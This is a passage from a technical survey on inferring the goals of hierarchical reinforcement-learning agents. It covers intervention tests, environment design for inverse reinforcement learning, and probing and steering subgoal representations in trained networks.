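Other tests change either the manager or the worker and leave the other alone. The first keeps the same worker but gives the manager a new task. This can help explain the detour through C′ in the two-row corridor, which the agent takes either because the manager ordered a visit to C′ or because the worker dislikes the step from B to C. The observer puts the agent at B and gives the manager a task in which only reaching D matters. A worker without the dislike crosses to the other row 11% of the time, and a worker with it crosses 67% of the time, so one crossing favours the dislike by about 6 to 1.

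If the detour persists, the worker may still be acting on a false belief about the step from B to C, or out of habit. If the worker learns from experience, leading it across several times should correct a false belief, whereas a real dislike of the step would remain.

A substitution test is a smaller change of task, in which the observer supplies whatever the subgoal was supposed to provide. If the observer fills the taxi's tank beforehand and the driver still stops at the petrol station, the need for fuel cannot explain the stop. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) uses interventions on subgoals to learn about the environment rather than to infer an agent's goals. Its learner obtains one resource, such as stone, and then explores to find which others it can now reach. It learns, for example, that a pickaxe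 requires wood and stone. Knowing this helps an observer choose substitution tests, because an agent that gathers wood on the way to a pickaxe may want the wood only for the pickaxe.

Changing the dynamics but keeping the same manager can distinguish the single subgoal D from the chain B, C and D with rewards of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If the observer opens a one-step shortcut from A to D, a worker with the order "D" takes it 77% of the time and a worker with the order "B" takes it 15%, so one use of the shortcut favours the single subgoal by about 5 to 1. This holds only if the worker knows about the shortcut and the manager doesn't change its order when the shortcut opens. New dynamics can also expose shaping in the worker's reward, as the theorem of Rolland and colleagues implies, but only if the exit value stays the same.

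The third option is to bypass the manager and send the worker a subgoal directly. With the worker in cell 3, two subgoals are enough to distinguish three kinds of worker that could all have produced the same walk to the right. The entries are probabilities of stepping right.

| Worker | Order "cell 2" | Order "cell 4" |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 13% | 87% |
| Does the opposite | 87% | 13% |
| Ignores orders and wants cell 4 | 87% | 87% |

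This test shows the observer how to interpret the manager's orders, since an order given to an obedient worker has the opposite purpose from the same order given to a contrary one. It gives no information about the manager's goal.

### Choosing environments that reveal a reward

In the examples so far, the observer had two or three hypotheses and could pick a test by hand. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how an observer should choose environments when any reward is possible. Some ambiguity can't be resolved, because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, doesn't change behaviour in any environment. They treat rewards that differ only in these ways as equivalent. They call the remaining ambiguity "experimental" because observing behaviour in another environment could resolve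 it.

If the observer can set the transition probabilities freely, Amin and Singh's procedure has two phases:

1. Give the agent a choice between pairs of states. Each environment can compare many pairs at once and halves the number of candidates for the best state. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. In every other state, let the agent either stay or take a gamble between the best and the worst state, then adjust the odds until it is indifferent.

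Suppose a state is worth 0.3 on a scale where the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. The agent prefers a gamble with a 50% chance of the best state and a 50% chance of the worst, but prefers to stay when the chance of the best state is only 25%, so the state's value lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Each further gamble halves that interval. For a town of 100 junctions, about 21 environments would determine every reward to within 0.01. The number of environments grows in proportion to $\log(d/\epsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\epsilon$ is the permitted error.

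Few experimenters can make a mouse move from any place to any other, but they can build walls. Amin and Singh therefore also consider a fixed list of possible environments, and in each round pick the one guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of candidate rewards. If the best possible strategy needs $n$ environments, this greedy rule needs at most $4.6n$ to rule out the same volume, to within 1% of the total. They tested the approach in mazes of 100 cells, with a reward of 10 in one cell, 1 in five others and 0 elsewhere. The best estimate from any single maze had an error above 5 in at least one cell.

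Changing the agent's reward can work as well as changing the map. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a person has a fixed private reward and that each task adds a known reward to it. For a driver, the private reward might cover courtesy towards pedestrians, and the task's reward might cover parking in a particular space. If the observer chooses the tasks, the number of demonstrations needed grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$. If someone else chooses them, the private reward may never be identifiable, but a learner that receives a demonstration after each serious mistake makes at most on the order of $d^2 \log(d/\epsilon)$ such mistakes.

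Known incentives can also help distinguish a manager that wants D from one that wants to avoid D but always picks the worst order. If the observer adds an incentive for visiting some other cell, the first manager becomes more inclined to send the worker there and the second less so. The observer still has to assume that the agent treats the incentive as a reward, which is reasonable for water and a thirsty mouse. Armstrong and Mindermann say every observer needs an assumption of this kind.

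### Noisy agents and limited demonstrations

Both papers assume that the agent always acts optimally. As *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, seeing such an agent once in each state is enough to determine its policy. A Boltzmann agent sometimes acts suboptimally, so the observer needs repeated demonstrations and has to choose them carefully.

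Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give one rule for this. Let $\ell_R(T,\pi)$ be the loss from following policy $\pi$ in environment $T$ when the true reward is $R$. The observer averages the loss over the rewards that are still plausible and chooses the environment in which even the best compromise does badly:

$$\max_T \min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_R\big[\ell_R(T,\pi)\big]$$

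In their example, a maze contains three goal squares and the agent always walks to the nearest. Repeating the same maze would reveal only one goal, however many demonstrations the observer collects. The rule picks new mazes in which a different goal is nearest, and recovers all three. It ignores uncertainty about squares that no sensible route would visit in any available maze. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead choose scenarios by how much information they are expected to provide. Buening and colleagues prove that if the quantity above falls to zero, the average of the plausible rewards gives optimal behaviour in every available environment, but they do not prove how soon it reaches zero.

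In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study an observer that chooses the environments in which it watches an agent. The observer first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks the environment whose best policy depends most on the parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations have left uncertain. After $n$ rounds, the loss from planning with the inferred reward is of order $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors, even in the worst available environment. This rate does not depend on the number of environments. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally useful reward. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the observer knows how noisy the agent is.

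All four guarantees assume one reward and one planner that adapts fully to each new environment, so none of them covers an agent with two levels. A manager that keeps giving its old orders after the map has changed would not adapt in this way, and neither would a worker with a habit. Cundy and Filan found that ignoring habits can make an observer increasingly sure of the wrong reward. Villin and colleagues extend their result to agents that depart from the model, but this adds an error proportional to how suboptimal the agent is. An observer could use this extension to treat a hierarchical agent as a flawed one-level agent, but more rounds would not remove the added error.

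*Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) comes closer to the hierarchical problem. Its algorithm makes yes-or-no queries about whether particular sequences of subgoals complete a task, builds a diagram of the task's stages from the answers, and uses it when learning a reward. The queries show which orders of subgoals would work, but not why a manager prefers one working order to another.

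### Subgoals inside a trained network

When the agent is artificial, the observer can also examine its internal workings. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the next action of agents that had to visit coloured cells in a set order. One setting was a grid, and the other used a simulated four-legged robot. The training data contained no subgoal labels or rewards, but the researchers knew the order of colours in each task and could check inferred subgoals against it.

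They first trained a probe, a linear classifier that predicts the current subgoal from the network's internal activations. In the grid, which had four possible subgoals, the probe's accuracy rose from 30% to about 50% around the middle of the network. The probe also gave the correct subgoal a higher probability as the network processed more of the walk.

They then froze the network and added a second one, which they call a metacontroller, to discover the subgoals without labels. It alters the first network's activations according to a code $z_t$, which it updates by

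$$z_t = u_t\, \tilde z_t + (1-u_t)\, z_{t-1}$$

Here $\tilde z_t$ is a proposed new code, and the gate $u_t$ lies between 0 and 1. A value of 0 keeps the old code and a value of 1 replaces it with the new one, so the gate acts as an option's termination. During training, the metacontroller receives the whole recording, including what happens later, and learns to improve the prediction of each action. A penalty limits how much information the codes can carry.

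Although nothing in the training explicitly rewarded rare switching, the gate stayed near 0 most of the time and jumped to nearly 1 when the subgoal changed. Kobayashi and colleagues call the segmentation essentially perfect. Their evidence is plots of the gate against the true subgoals for three example trajectories from each setting. A network of this type does not find the right boundaries under every training procedure. When they trained both networks together on the same kind of data, most settings of the penalty produced a single switch at the very beginning.

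The answer key also describes the task more closely than it describes the demonstrator. In each cell, the robot that produced the recordings received the compass direction of the shortest route and a reward for moving that way, not an order such as "go to blue". The metacontroller therefore recovered the stages of the task, which need not match any hierarchy inside the robot.

Alikhasi and Lelis had earlier extracted options from small networks that were not designed to be hierarchical. Each hidden unit in these networks is either off, with output zero, or on, with output that depends linearly on its input. Fixing some units as on or off gives a simpler policy. Each unit can be fixed on, fixed off or left free, so a network with one layer of $d$ hidden units contains $3^d$ of these policies, or 59,049 for ten units. Each option runs one of them for a fixed number of steps.

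To choose among the many possible options, Alikhasi and Lelis look for those that would make earlier successful runs easy to find by chance. They score a run by dividing its length by its probability under random choices. With four possible actions, a particular run of four steps scores $4/0.25^4 = 1{,}024$. Adding one option that performs the whole run gives the agent five choices and lowers the score to about 20. In two grid worlds, the selected options helped new agents learn related tasks faster, which is evidence that the options are useful. However, finding options does not show that the original agent used them, because the method can extract options from a network trained without any. There was also no known hierarchy to compare them with.

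In a stricter comparison, the experimenter would build an agent with a manager and workers, hide the labels, run the recovery method, and score the segments, the worker policies and each level's reward separately. PRISM's gridworld test did part of this with two known intentions. The comparison should also include an agent with no hierarchy, because a method can find options where there are none, as Option-GAIL did with the hopper.

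### Readable signals and the worker's goal

A probe that reads "cell 4" from an agent's activations shows that the information is present, but the worker may not use it. Suppose a manager orders "cell 4" whenever food is on the right, and the worker has learned to ignore the order and walk towards food. The probe could be right every time, yet replacing the order with "cell 2" would not change the worker's next step.

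Kobayashi and colleagues could read subgoals from the middle layer of their networks through to the last, but changing the activations steered behaviour best near the middle. A layer where subgoals can be read is therefore not always the best place to control behaviour. The networks had learned to predict demonstrators, so the subgoals read from them are estimates of the demonstrators' subgoals.

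One experiment tested whether the discovered codes had any effect by taking a code that had been active when the robot reached a colour in one layout and inserting it in others. Inserting the code for "go to blue" at step 30 raised the success rate from 23% to 36%. For a sequence of colours that never occurred in training, inserting the code for the second colour raised the success rate from 10% to 24%. Since the layouts differed, these gains suggest that a code refers to a colour rather than a fixed place. But the robot still failed in most attempts, so the code influences where it goes, but other parts of the network can override it.

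To find out what a worker pursues, an observer can combine such an insertion with displacement. The observer keeps the order at "blue" and moves the blue cell to the other side of the robot. A worker that pursues blue should turn round, while one that has learned to treat the order as "keep going left" should carry on.
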